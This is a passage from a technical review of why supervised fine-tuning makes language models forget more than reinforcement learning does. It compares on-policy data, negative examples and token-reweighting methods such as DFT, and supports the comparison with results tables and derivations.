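| Model and target | SFT gain | SFT drop | REINFORCE gain | REINFORCE drop | GRPO gain | GRPO drop |
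|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, IFEval | 25.2 | 27.8 | 17.8 | 7.7 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 8B, MMLU | 11.1 | 38.5 | 8.6 | −0.1 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 8B, Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 7.5 | −0.8 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 7B, IFEval | 24.2 | 5.6 | 5.7 | 2.9 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, MMLU | 9.4 | 14.6 | 6.4 | −0.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, Countdown | 10.4 | 29.2 | 11.9 | −0.1 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

SFT caused more forgetting than GRPO in every row. On IFEval it also produced larger gains, so part of the extra forgetting there could come from learning more. That can't explain the result for Llama on MMLU, where SFT gained less than GRPO and still lost 38.5 points on other tasks.

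Both models also got worse at ordinary conversation after SFT. AlpacaEval measures how often a judge prefers a model's reply to one from GPT-4. The Llama model's win rate fell from 41.6% to 23.5%, 11.6% and 0.0% after SFT on IFEval, MMLU and Countdown respectively, but stayed between 41.2% and 43.1% after RL on the same tasks. Qwen's fell from 36.5% to 22.5%, 19.9% and 0.4% after SFT, and to no lower than 34.6% after RL.

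The Countdown results are weaker evidence than the MMLU and IFEval rows. Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) point out in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* that the released Countdown demonstrations contain no reasoning, and they left the task out of their own reruns for that reason. A model trained to answer without reasoning may do badly at conversation and mathematics regardless of who wrote its examples.

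GRPO differs from SFT in more than the source of its answers, so Chen and colleagues removed its other features in turn. The KL penalty mattered only for the Llama models on IFEval. To test the advantage estimate, they used REINFORCE. With a reward of 1 or 0 and no baseline, wrong answers contribute nothing to REINFORCE's reward gradient, so the reward part of training is SFT on correct answers the model has just written. REINFORCE generally forgot little, but it also tended to learn less than SFT, so the fairest comparison is between runs with similar gains. For Qwen on Countdown, REINFORCE gained 11.9 points and SFT 10.4. For Llama on MMLU, they gained 8.6 and 11.1. SFT lost 29.2 and 38.5 points elsewhere in those runs, and REINFORCE lost none. Shenfeld and colleagues compared four training objectives and also attribute the reduced forgetting to on-policy data rather than negative examples.

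*On-policy distillation* also separates writing the answers from judging them. The student writes a response, and the teacher's probabilities supply a training signal at every token. In *SFT, RL, and On-Policy Distillation Through a Distributional Lens*, the blogger nrehiew trained one teacher with SFT and another with RL to repair code with minimal edits, then distilled each into a student. On a general programming benchmark, the SFT teacher scored 28.6% and its student 29.7%, so the student had lost less than the model that supervised it. nrehiew concludes that the source of the responses matters a lot and the teacher perhaps less. The scores support the first claim but not the second, because the RL teacher's student scored 31.4%. The two students therefore differed by 1.7 points, more than the 1.1 points between the SFT teacher and its student.

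### Correct answers sampled once

If the harm came only from answers the model did not write, a model could safely fine-tune on its own correct answers. Chen and colleagues call this method *Self-SFT*. The initial model answers each prompt five times, and every correct answer goes into a fixed dataset for fine-tuning. They report the following drops for their two smaller models.

| Model and target | Self-SFT | SFT on 70B teacher | GRPO |
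|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B, IFEval | 6.9 | 26.2 | 1.6 |
| Llama 1B, MMLU | 34.6 | 28.9 | 0.3 |
| Llama 1B, Countdown | 25.3 | 24.2 | −0.6 |
| Qwen 1.5B, IFEval | 3.0 | 6.2 | 0.6 |
| Qwen 1.5B, MMLU | 14.0 | 11.9 | 0.5 |
| Qwen 1.5B, Countdown | 19.5 | 29.5 | 0.9 |

Self-written answers helped considerably on IFEval, but in three of the six cases they led to more forgetting than the teacher's answers. *Surgical Post-Training* (2026) similarly reports that SFT on the models' own filtered answers barely improved Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B on the target and still caused notable forgetting.

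Self-SFT does severe damage, which is hard to reconcile with the theory. By the lemma, the initial model's correct answers come from the distribution closest to that model that is always right, so self-SFT's target is already the best one under the theory.

Part of the problem may be that five answers represent a distribution poorly. There are so many possible long responses that nearly every sample is a different text. On a fixed set of samples, the SFT loss is lowest when the model gives all its probability to those texts, and the lemma does not cover that outcome.

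*On-Policy Distillation* (2025), a post from the AI company Thinking Machines, shows the problem in an even simpler case. The researchers sampled answers to general chat prompts from Qwen3-32B and fine-tuned the same model on them, unfiltered. The average gradient is zero at the start because the answers come from the model's own distribution, so an infinitely large batch would change nothing. Yet instruction following got worse at every practical learning rate. The researchers suggest that each finite batch differs slightly from the model's true distribution and moves the weights a little, so the saved answers become off-policy.

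The source of the answers seems to be only part of the explanation. Averaged over the starting model's full distribution of answers, the loss is lowest at the starting model, so training on a large enough sample of those answers should bring the model back after it drifts. If it doesn't come back, the size of the updates probably matters too.

### How fresh the answers must be

RL samples new answers at every step, which is slow and takes a lot of compute. Chen and colleagues tried a compromise called *Iterative-SFT*. At the start of each epoch (a pass through the training prompts), the current model writes a new set of answers, then trains on the correct ones. They tested it on both Qwen models, with IFEval and MMLU as targets, and continued until its accuracy was comparable to or higher than that of SFT on the teacher's answers. There was little or no forgetting, even though the answers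 were up to an epoch old.

In the first epoch, Self-SFT and the method contrasted with it both train on correct answers from the initial model. If their other settings also match, the extra forgetting must come from Self-SFT's second and last epoch, when it trains on the same answers again. A second pass over a small fixed set does push the model further toward those exact texts, but it is surprising that one pass would have such a large effect. Comparing the two methods at the end of the first epoch would help to settle whether it does.

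Khan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *TMS*, propose that as the model changes during training, it becomes more likely to produce valid solutions that differ from its fixed examples, and that SFT then makes large corrections that disturb other abilities. They measure the mismatch between the model and the examples by the loss on held-out examples from the target task. When they fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model on MATH, this loss fell until step 1,000 and then rose. Accuracy on a set of science questions fell from 66.9% to 45.2% over the full run. But it had already fallen to 52.3% by step 1,000, so about two thirds of the drop came while the measured mismatch was still shrinking.

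Their remedy gives a different reason to doubt that the answers must be fresh. They save answers from ten checkpoints of an ordinary SFT run, mix them with the original examples, and train a new copy of the base model on the mixture. They report that this preserves more old ability than plain or iterative SFT, though less than RL. The new copy wrote none of these answers, and some come from checkpoints much further along in training. Chen and colleagues found much the same when they used answers from a GRPO run as SFT data. The resulting model gained slightly less than the GRPO model and forgot only slightly more. These results suggest that answers can come from another checkpoint as long as they resemble what the model could plausibly write at some point during training.

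However, training on answers the model wrote itself can still cause forgetting. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) describes SFT on successful answers from a "self-teacher", a copy of the model with extra help in its prompt. This SFT did worse on a programming task and caused more forgetting than training on the model's own unaided attempts. With the extra help, the copy may write answers that the model would seldom give without it.

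Self-written answers can also improve replay. *On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) trained three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on a series of tasks. In the hardest case, plain SFT lowered scores on earlier tasks by an average of 13.93 points. Replaying the model's own outputs cut the loss to 0.65 points with a 10% replay budget and to 2.29 points with a 1% budget. With the 1% budget, forgetting was 46% lower than with a tuned version of ordinary replay. Replaying low-scoring answers worked worse than ordinary replay, so the quality of the answers matters as well as their source.

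### The same off-model answers with gentler settings

Joshi and colleagues pose the most serious challenge to this view. They reran some of these experiments with the same data but different training settings. For Llama 8B on MMLU, they first reproduced the severe forgetting with a learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-5}$ and 128 examples per update. They then lowered the learning rate to $10^{-5}$ and the batch size to 16 examples, and changed nothing else.

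| Model and target | Original SFT gain / drop | Gentler SFT gain / drop | GRPO gain / drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, MMLU | 9.3 / 33.0 | 12.1 / −0.6 | 12.0 / 1.2 |
| Llama 8B, IFEval | 22.6 / 25.9 | 18.2 / 1.6 | 21.4 / 2.0 |
| Llama 1B, MMLU | 4.3 / 24.0 | 6.2 / 2.7 | 8.7 / 0.1 |
| Llama 1B, IFEval | 26.3 / 20.8 | 24.6 / 3.9 | 21.6 / 0.3 |

The answers in the first two columns came from the same teacher, so most of the forgetting in the original runs was avoidable even with off-model data. With the 8B model, SFT now forgot no more than GRPO, but with the 1B model, GRPO still forgot clearly less.

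Chen and colleagues had also tried a lower learning rate, on Self-SFT. It reduced forgetting, but the model didn't reach the same target accuracy even after ten epochs. Joshi and colleagues may have done better because they cut the batch size from 128 examples to 16, which allows eight times as many updates per epoch. The original learning rate also differs between sources. Chen and colleagues' paper gives $5 \times 10^{-6}$ for its larger models, while Joshi and colleagues took their higher SFT rate from the paper's released training script.

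The criticism applies less to the trade-off curves of Shenfeld and colleagues, which already take the best results from many settings. The two sets of results may even agree. On the same kind of chemistry questions, with a 7B model, Joshi and colleagues gained 34.6 points with SFT and lost an average of 1.4 points on other tasks. Choosing settings only for chemistry accuracy added 2.2 points to the gain and raised the average loss to 8.5 points. Both sets of results show a steep decline on other tasks near the highest chemistry accuracy, but in those of Joshi and colleagues, much of the gain came before that decline, with little loss.

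On-policy training can also cause catastrophic forgetting when the learning rate is high. Joshi and colleagues found this with self-distillation fine-tuning, in which the model writes an answer and learns from the token probabilities of a copy that has seen the demonstration. The method did, however, tolerate a wider range of learning rates than SFT. With settings chosen for both learning and retention, the two methods performed about equally on chemistry and tool use. On bar-exam questions, self-distillation gained 26.7 points and lost 5.4 in retention, while SFT gained 23.3 and lost 9.9. On-policy data therefore seems to reduce the risk of forgetting, though by more on some tasks than on others.

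### Tasks that suit on-policy data

All of these direct comparisons between SFT and RL use language models with at most 8 billion parameters, and Chen and colleagues list larger models and datasets as an open question. A program can check the answers in their three target tasks, which suits RL and makes it easy to filter a model's own responses. Many uses of SFT, such as teaching a writing style, have no such check.

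On-policy data also requires the model to succeed some of the time. The lemma's minimum KL divergence is $-\log p(S)$, which is 0.105 nats for a model that is right 90% of the time and 4.6 nats for one that is right 1% of the time. In the second case, even the closest perfect distribution is far away, and 99 of every 100 samples are wrong and can't be used. New facts are an extreme example. Thinking Machines fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on internal company documents it had never seen. This raised its accuracy on questions about them from 18% to 43% but lowered its IFEval score from 85% to 45%. The model could hardly have sampled those facts from itself, so some of the training text had to come from elsewhere.

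## The view that negative examples are what is missing

One possible reason RL causes little forgetting is that it trains on negative examples, which positive-only SFT lacks. In GRPO, a sampled answer is a negative example whenever it scores below its group's average. If negative examples do explain the low forgetting, that would help with tasks where a model can't be trained on its own answers, because SFT could add negative examples more easily.

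A demonstration shows that one response is good, but not whether the model's other possible responses are good or bad. A model that is right 90% of the time has only a few errors to correct, but imitation makes every alternative to the demonstrated answer less likely, including the valid ones. On this view, the model drifts because the data never identifies its errors, so training suppresses good habits along with bad ones. A negative example would identify an error directly. *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?* (2025) reports that during a critical phase of training, each extra negative example can improve accuracy ten times as much as each extra positive one.

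That finding is about accuracy and doesn't establish whether negative examples also prevent forgetting, because a model can get better at its task, and even at related tasks, while losing unrelated abilities.

### What a negative example does to the gradient

SFT already lowers the logits of answers that aren't demonstrated, and it lowers the most likely ones most. A negative example instead reverses the sign of the gradient for the answer it contains. In the three-answer example, making C the negative example changes the logits of A, B and C in the proportions +0.6, +0.3 and −0.9, so only C's logit falls, and the other two rise in proportion to their answers' current probabilities. When repeated steps have halved C's probability to 5%, the KL from base is 0.024 nats, compared with 0.68 nats for SFT on B at the same accuracy.

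As a side effect, the valid answer B loses a little probability. After the softmax correction, the log-probabilities start to move in the proportions +0.24 for A, −0.06 for B and −1.26 for C. Ren proves a general version of this in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, showing that most of the probability taken from a negative example goes to whichever other output was already the most likely. Ren calls this the *squeezing effect*.

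Training against a negative example that the model would hardly ever have given brings little benefit but still causes squeezing. Suppose the question had a fourth answer, D, with a probability of 0.1%. Pushing the model away from D would initially change the log-probabilities of A, B and C in the proportions +0.14, −0.16 and −0.36, so the distribution would still sharpen around A. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that take images as well as text, traces squeezing to "easy" negatives of this sort. Near misses should be more useful, and *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) trains a separate model to write wrong solutions with plausible reasoning.

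Training on negative examples also has no natural stopping point. The push on a demonstrated token fades as its probability $p$ approaches one, but the push on a negative token is proportional to $1-p$, so it grows as the token becomes less likely, and the loss has no lower limit. Practical methods therefore weaken the push. DPO (direct preference optimization), for example, trains on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. *On-Policy Distillation with Negative-Policy Rollouts* (2026) sets out the DPO loss, which passes the gap between the two responses through a sigmoid function, so the push shrinks as the gap widens.

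### What Lai and colleagues claim

*Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training* (Lai, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) claims that RL makes smaller updates than SFT in the directions that matter for old tasks, and that the variance of the rewards sets the size of RL's updates. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the negative-example view to this paper, and Chen and colleagues describe it as crediting a particular advantage estimator, but neither description quite fits.

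Lai and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, which takes images and text, on seven question-answering tasks one after another. They compared SFT with three RL algorithms that differ mainly in what they subtract from an answer's reward to get the advantage. GRPO subtracts the mean reward of all the answers sampled for the same question, RLOO subtracts the mean reward of the other sampled answers, and ReMax subtracts the reward of the answer the model gives when it always picks the most likely token. In the table, "forgetting" is the average drop from a task's best accuracy during the sequence to its final accuracy. MMMU and MMLU-Pro are general benchmarks, and the table shows their results for one of two prompt formats.

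| Method | Final accuracy | Forgetting | Change on MMMU | Change on MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 54.0 | 10.4 | −12.0 | −16.9 |
| GRPO | 60.0 | 2.3 | +2.1 | +0.8 |
| RLOO | 59.6 | 2.1 | +1.6 | −2.4 |
| ReMax | 53.9 | 3.8 | −3.4 | −12.1 |

All three RL algorithms forgot less of the earlier tasks than SFT did, so the result doesn't depend on one estimator. ReMax still lost 12.1 points on MMLU-Pro in one prompt format, although it gained a point in the other. The comparison is confounded because SFT used a learning rate ten times as high as RL and much smaller batches. RL also learned some tasks less well than SFT. On questions about pathology images, GRPO finished at 41.3% and SFT at 62.2%.

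The researchers then looked for the cause. Removing GRPO's KL penalty left final accuracy at 59.5%, though training became unstable and needed restarts, and the score on a test of hallucinated objects fell by 12.4 points in one prompt format. Removing written-out reasoning left final accuracy at 59.4%. Since neither seemed to be the main factor, they turned to theory. They define the *forgetting risk* of an update $g$ as $g^\top F g$, where the matrix $F$ measures how sensitive the old tasks' predictions are to changes in the weights. Their theorem, for rewards $r$ between 0 and 1, is

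$$\mathbb{E}\big[\text{risk}(g_{\text{RL}})\big] = \mathrm{Var}(r) \cdot \text{risk}(g_{\text{SFT}}) + \mathcal{E}$$

The variance can't exceed 1/4, so if the error term $\mathcal{E}$ is negligible, an RL update has at most a quarter of the risk of an SFT update. Wrong answers add to the variance, but they have no special protective role in the theorem.

The error term can be large even when the policy is reasonably accurate, although Lai and colleagues describe it as small in that case. For example, if a model with a single adjustable logit chooses between one right and one wrong answer and is right 90% of the time, the squared gradient for SFT on the right answer is 0.01. Without its error term, the theorem predicts 0.0009 for RL. The actual average for one sampled answer, with the mean reward as the baseline, is 0.066. Nearly all of it comes from the one sample in ten that is wrong, because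 both the advantage and the gradient are large there. Averaging over many samples lowers the figure to about 0.008, only a little below SFT. In this case negative examples make a single RL update riskier.

The theorem also fits GRPO poorly, because GRPO divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the rewards, which cancels the scaling by variance. The effect remains only in the extreme case where all the sampled answers to a prompt score the same, so every advantage is zero and the rewards produce no update. SFT keeps training on such prompts, including ones the model has already mastered. This may be why SFT drifts further, but REINFORCE also keeps training on mastered prompts, and it generally forgot little in Chen and colleagues' experiments.

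### Adding failures to supervised fine-tuning

If negative examples were the missing ingredient, adding them to SFT should help. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RIFT*, sample eight answers from the model to each of several thousand mathematics problems and keep all of them. Correct answers get a weight $r$ of +1.0 and wrong ones −0.2. The loss treats the two groups differently:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{correct}}\big[r \log \pi(y \mid x)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{wrong}}\big[r\, \pi(y \mid x)\big]$$

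The second term uses the probability of a wrong answer instead of its logarithm, so it pushes less against the answer as the answer becomes unlikely. Liu and colleagues warn that the logarithmic version makes training collapse and can cause catastrophic forgetting.

The natural comparison for RIFT is rejection-sampling fine-tuning, which is the same procedure as self-SFT. Across three models and two sets of problems, RIFT's average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks was between 1.8 and 11.4 points higher. The largest gain was for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which scored 22.5% before training, 24.3% after SFT on reference solutions, 25.6% after rejection-sampling fine-tuning and 37.0% after RIFT.

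Some of that gain may come from the learning rate rather than the wrong answers. RIFT used one-fifth the learning rate of rejection-sampling fine-tuning, and the learning rate alone can change results a great deal. If the average token in a 300-token answer has a probability of 0.8, the whole answer has a probability of about $10^{-29}$, and the gradient of the formula's second term shrinks with it. Wrong answers of that length can therefore affect training only if the loss works on single tokens or adjusts for length. All seven benchmarks test mathematics, so the results support a claim about accuracy but don't show whether RIFT reduces forgetting.

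In *Forgetting*, whose title refers to deliberate unlearning, Taheri Ghahrizjani, Wang and colleagues (2025) take their negative examples from inside the good answers. They fine-tune a reference model on a separate part of the data and score each training token by how much its loss fell between the base model and the reference model. They then train on the top 70% of tokens with ordinary SFT and lower the probability of the remaining 30%, with a weight that starts small and rises to about a quarter of the weight on the top 70%.

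The training data was a mixture of general instructions, and the tests covered truthfulness, yes/no questions, logic, multilingual questions and arithmetic. The table gives average scores for three Llama models. "Ignoring" means dropping the low-scoring tokens without training the model to make them less likely. Its scores use the best cut-off the researchers found.

| Model | Base | SFT on all tokens | Ignoring | Unlearning |
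|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 27.6 | 30.4 | 32.4 | 34.9 |
| 3B | 37.4 | 46.9 | 48.8 | 52.2 |
| 8B | 42.7 | 51.0 | 55.1 | 59.3 |

With the same 70% of tokens kept in both cases, the 3B model scored 48.4 when training ignored the rest and 52.2 when it unlearned them. This isolates the effect of training against negative examples better than the *RIFT* comparison does. Unlearning may also help retention. On the yes/no questions, SFT lowered the 1B model's score from 63.8% to 59.8%, and unlearning raised it to 65.4%. But the researchers chose the strength of the unlearning by its results on these same benchmarks, and they weren't specifically measuring forgetting. Their negative tokens are those that the reference model had not learned to predict better, which aren't necessarily errors.

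A third study, *Learning from Mistakes* (Tian, Ma and colleagues, 2026), uses the word "negative" in another sense. It trains models to *imitate* reasoning that led to a wrong final answer, using the ordinary SFT loss. Qwen3-8B wrote the solutions, and each student model learned from either correct solutions or the same number of wrong ones. These are the average scores after training on mathematics.

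| Student | Mathematics: correct / wrong solutions | General reasoning: base | General reasoning: correct / wrong solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 38.6 / 37.2 | 24.1 | 41.5 / 52.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 53.5 / 53.5 | 44.5 | 51.4 / 66.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 68.2 / 63.8 | 53.2 | 65.9 / 75.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 72.0 / 74.1 | 55.6 | 71.3 / 81.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.7 / 20.5 | 23.1 | 36.7 / 51.1 |

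Most of this is better generalisation, since the students improved on their base models either way. The drop in Llama's MMLU score does look like forgetting, though. It fell from 66.5% to 42.0% after training on correct solutions, but only to 62.1% after training on wrong ones. The training didn't push the model away from any response, so the benefit can't come from learning what to avoid. Tian and colleagues think wrong solutions slow overfitting because they vary more than correct ones. When the students trained on general-knowledge questions instead, the advantage on other kinds of task was much smaller.

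It is unclear how flawed the wrong solutions were. Tian and colleagues had another model label the errors in 3,660 of the mathematics solutions, and it labelled 2,599 of them "evaluation system". If that means the grading was at fault, much of the reasoning may have been sound. *Unearthing Gems from Stones* (2025) also found wrong solutions very useful, though less so than correct ones. A 14B model fine-tuned on 19,000 wrong solutions beat the standard instruction-tuned version by 31.67 points on a mathematics competition, but trailed a model trained on correct solutions by 5–10% across benchmarks.

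### Crossing negative examples with on-policy data

Shenfeld and colleagues directly tested whether a lack of negative examples explains forgetting. They trained on science questions with four objectives, which vary both whether the answers come from the current model and whether training includes negative examples.

| | Answers from the current model | Answers from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| With negative examples | GRPO | SimPO |
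| Without negative examples | 1–0 Reinforce | SFT |

1–0 Reinforce is REINFORCE with a reward of 1 or 0 and no baseline. SimPO is a preference method, like DPO but without a reference model. Its correct answers $y_w$ were the SFT data, and its wrong answers $y_l$ came from an external model. The loss was

$$-\log \sigma\big(\log \pi(y_w \mid x) - \log \pi(y_l \mid x) - 1\big)$$

where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function. The researchers chose it because simply subtracting the log-likelihood of wrong answers made training unstable.

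1–0 Reinforce showed a trade-off between learning and forgetting similar to GRPO's, while SimPO's was closer to SFT's. The two on-policy methods, GRPO and 1–0 Reinforce, also reached the same accuracy as the other two with much smaller KL divergence from the base model. Shenfeld and colleagues conclude that on-policy data is what matters. The experiment shows that a model can retain its abilities without explicit negative examples, and that adding some negative examples to off-model data doesn't prevent forgetting.

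It is less decisive about negative examples in general. The left column of the table is a weak test, because on-policy training without negatives contains a hidden push against wrong answers. Probabilities sum to one, so the average of $\nabla \log \pi(y)$ over the model's own answers is zero. With a reward $R$ of 1 or 0, it follows that

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[R(y)\,\nabla \log \pi(y)\big] = -\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[(1-R(y))\,\nabla \log \pi(y)\big]$$

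Training only on correct answers (the left side) and only pushing away from wrong answers (the right side) give the same update on average. In the three-answer example, GRPO also moves the logits in the same proportions. We would therefore expect the similar results for GRPO and 1–0 Reinforce whether or not pushing away from errors is important.

The right column doesn't have this problem, but its wrong answers came from another model. Many of them may have been easy negatives, mistakes that the student would rarely have made. So SimPO's failure to reduce forgetting is weak evidence about what would happen if the negatives were the student's own mistakes.

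The equality holds only on average, and real training uses a few samples at a time. Raising the probability of one sampled correct answer lowers the probability of all the others, including correct ones, while lowering the probability of one sampled wrong answer raises that of everything else. This may explain a result in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, for which Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) trained two mathematics-capable models on only the wrong samples or only the correct ones. Training on wrong samples alone improved pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ answers is right, for every $k$ up to 256. Training on correct samples alone improved accuracy on a single try but lowered pass@k at large $k$. These results concern accuracy and variety, and a separate test would be needed to show whether the models retain other abilities.

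In *Improving Reasoning Ability via Asynchronous On-Policy Self-Distillation under Positive Rollouts*, Xu and Fang (2026) argue that RL does not need to train on wrong answers. Their method, *positive-only policy optimisation* (POPO), samples answers from the current model, discards the wrong ones, and gives more weight to the correct answers to which the model assigns higher probability. It also keeps the model's internal representations close to those of a slowly updated copy. Xu and Fang prove that an "implicit negative gradient" remains.

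Apart from the effect of a term that encourages variety, this gradient is the same downward push that every SFT update applies, so the theorem can't explain why POPO should behave differently from SFT. The two methods differ in how they treat valid answers. SFT on B pushes A down hard. If POPO samples both A and B, it weights them two to one, as the base model does, and lowers only the wrong answer's logit. If it samples only A, it lowers B too.

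POPO scored higher than GRPO on average for all six models tested, by 0.6 to 3.1 points on pass@8 over five mathematics benchmarks. Its most prominent result, 36.67% against 30.00% on a 2025 competition, is a difference of two problems out of 30. POPO also differs from GRPO in ways other than leaving out wrong answers. When Xu and Fang removed the slow updating of the copy, a 1.5B model's average on two of the benchmarks fell from 37.3% to 30.9%. Adding the wrong answers back lowered the average to 30.7%, but that version reinforced them instead of penalising them. The study supports the claim that explicit negatives aren't necessary for accuracy. Its training data and benchmarks are all mathematical, so it doesn't test forgetting.

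An experiment to test whether negative examples prevent forgetting would give every run the same off-model demonstrations and vary only the wrong answers. One run would have no wrong answers, a second would train the student to avoid wrong answers from an external model, and a third would train it to avoid wrong answers freshly sampled from itself. A fourth would train the student to imitate its own wrong answers, to separate the effect of avoidance from that of variety. Each run would need its own tuned learning rate, and the runs would have to be compared on non-target tasks at equal target accuracy. The third run would then forget less than the others if the student's own mistakes protected old abilities, and the same amount if they only helped it learn faster. The DPO baseline in *RIFT* comes close to the third run, because it trains the model to prefer a reference solution whenever its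 own answer was wrong, but *RIFT* reports only the baseline's accuracy in mathematics.

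## The view that a few improbable tokens do most of the damage

Most tokens in a good demonstration are ones the base model would have predicted anyway, such as the end of a common word or the next symbol in an equation. A few had very low probability under the base model. On this view, those few cause most of the shift, especially where the model strongly predicted a different continuation. The remedy is to keep the demonstrations but train less on their improbable tokens, which requires neither negative examples nor answers sampled from the model.

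Arithmetic makes this view plausible for drift. Suppose training raises a demonstrated token's probability to 0.9 and shrinks all the others in proportion. The KL from base at that position is then 0.04 nats if the token started at 0.8, 0.51 nats if it started at 0.5, and 2.29 nats if it started at 0.001. Fitting one token that started at 0.001 therefore moves the model as far as fitting about fifty that started at 0.8. But this is drift on the training prompts, and only experiments can show whether the same tokens also cause forgetting.

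### The inverse-probability weight

Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, arrive at this view by writing the SFT gradient in the form of an RL gradient. RL averages over responses that the model samples, while SFT uses a given response $y^*$. The two forms match if each sampled response carries a suitable weight:

$$-\nabla \log \pi(y^* \mid x) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\frac{\mathbf{1}[y = y^*]}{\pi(y \mid x)}\, \nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)\right]$$

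This follows from writing the average as a sum over $y$, with each term multiplied by $\pi(y \mid x)$. Only the term for $y^*$ is nonzero, and in that term $\pi(y^* \mid x)$ cancels with its reciprocal. So SFT is a policy gradient with a reward of 1 for reproducing the demonstration exactly and 0 for anything else, with each response also weighted by one over its probability. The weight is 2 for a response with probability 0.5 and 1,000 for one with probability 0.001. Wu, Zhou and colleagues conclude that improbable demonstrations produce excessively large gradients and unstable training.

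That conclusion is too strong, because a response with probability 0.001 turns up in only one sample in a thousand, which exactly offsets its weight of 1,000. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT*, point out that the factor therefore doesn't make the real gradient unbounded. For a single token, the upward push on the demonstrated logit is $1-p$, which is 0.5 when $p$ is 0.5 and 0.999 when $p$ is 0.001, only about twice as large. The formula still reflects a real difference from RL, which would hardly ever sample the improbable response and so would push toward it very little on average.

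### A lower bound on the RL objective

A related result explains why SFT on filtered data works as well as it does, and when it might stop working. Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, start from the expected reward $J$ of a model $\pi$ and rewrite it as an average over a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which wrote the responses before anyone filtered them. They then apply the inequality $u \geq 1 + \log u$ to the ratio of the two probabilities:

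$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} R(y)\right] \;\geq\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[R(y)\left(1 + \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right)\right]$$

If $R$ is 1 for responses that pass the filter and 0 for the rest, the only part of the right-hand side that depends on the model is the average of $\log \pi(y)$ over the good responses. SFT maximises this average, so it raises a lower bound on the reward.

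The two sides are equal only when the ratio is 1 for every rewarded response, so the bound loosens as the model moves away from the reference. In the three-answer example, with the base model as the reference, the base model's accuracy and bound are both 0.9. The trimmed model has an accuracy of 0.95 and a bound of 0.949. The B-heavy model also has an accuracy of 0.95, but its bound is −0.26, which is uninformative because accuracy can't be negative.

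A loose bound doesn't by itself cause the drift. In this example the bound is highest at (2/3, 1/3, 0), the filtered distribution that rejection sampling gives, where the true accuracy is 1. But when good responses differ in reliability, the bound can be highest at a distribution that isn't the best one. Qin and Springenberg give the example of a choice between two levers, one that succeeds half the time and one that always does. If the reference model pulls each equally often, a third of the filtered data shows the worse lever, and a model that matches the data will pull it a third of the time.

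To address this, they multiply each example's log-probability by $q(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$, where $q$ is a slightly older copy of the model in training. The bound tightens as $q$ approaches the current model, but the weights become more erratic, so they clip or smooth the weights. They report 66.7% on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, and 64.1% on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, both better than ordinary SFT on the same data. These gains are in reasoning, and the bound concerns only the rewarded task, so neither is direct evidence about forgetting.

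### Dynamic Fine-Tuning

Wu, Zhou and colleagues cancel the inverse-probability weight by multiplying the loss by the model's own probability. Their method, *Dynamic Fine-Tuning* (DFT), does this for each token:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DFT}} = -\sum_t \mathrm{sg}[p_t]\, \log p_t$$

Here $p_t$ is the current probability of the demonstrated token, and $\mathrm{sg}$ ("stop gradient") means that training treats the factor as a constant. The size of the gradient on the demonstrated token's logit becomes $p_t(1-p_t)$, which is 0.25 when $p_t$ is 0.5 and about 0.001 when $p_t$ is 0.001. Because $p_t\,\nabla \log p_t = \nabla p_t$, DFT in effect maximises the sum of the demonstrated tokens' probabilities instead of the sum of their logarithms.

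Training on 100,000 worked mathematics problems raised Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's average score on five benchmarks from 15.9% to 18.0% with SFT and to 31.6% with DFT. DFT also beat SFT on the other four models. DFT's weighting does more than protect a model from other writers' wording, because it also helped when the model trained on its own correct answers. In that setting, DFT reached 35.4%, compared with 24.0% for ordinary rejection-sampling fine-tuning and 32.0% for GRPO.

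The derivation concerns whole responses, but weighting whole responses by their probabilities, which are far too small to provide a useful signal, left the average at 15.8%. The successful version instead weights each token by its probability given the demonstration's earlier tokens, rather than the model's own. It is therefore only loosely related to the RL gradient that motivated it.

DFT also favours answers that the model already gives high probability. Suppose two thirds of the demonstrations show A and one third show B, and the model gives A a probability of 0.6 and B 0.3. SFT's first update raises both logits, as it should. DFT multiplies each example's update by the model's probability for that answer, so the average update becomes +0.10 for A, −0.05 for B and −0.05 for C. This lowers the logit of B, a valid answer, as much as that of C, a wrong one. As A gains probability its weight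 grows further, and the best model under this objective gives A every time.

Zhu, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning*, identify the same feedback loop. They prove that DFT's weights give a tighter lower bound on the RL objective than SFT's, but nothing ties the model to its starting point, so training concentrates on a shrinking part of the data. When they trained LLaMA-2-7B on medical questions, DFT produced a high KL divergence from the base model. Their remedy adds a penalty:

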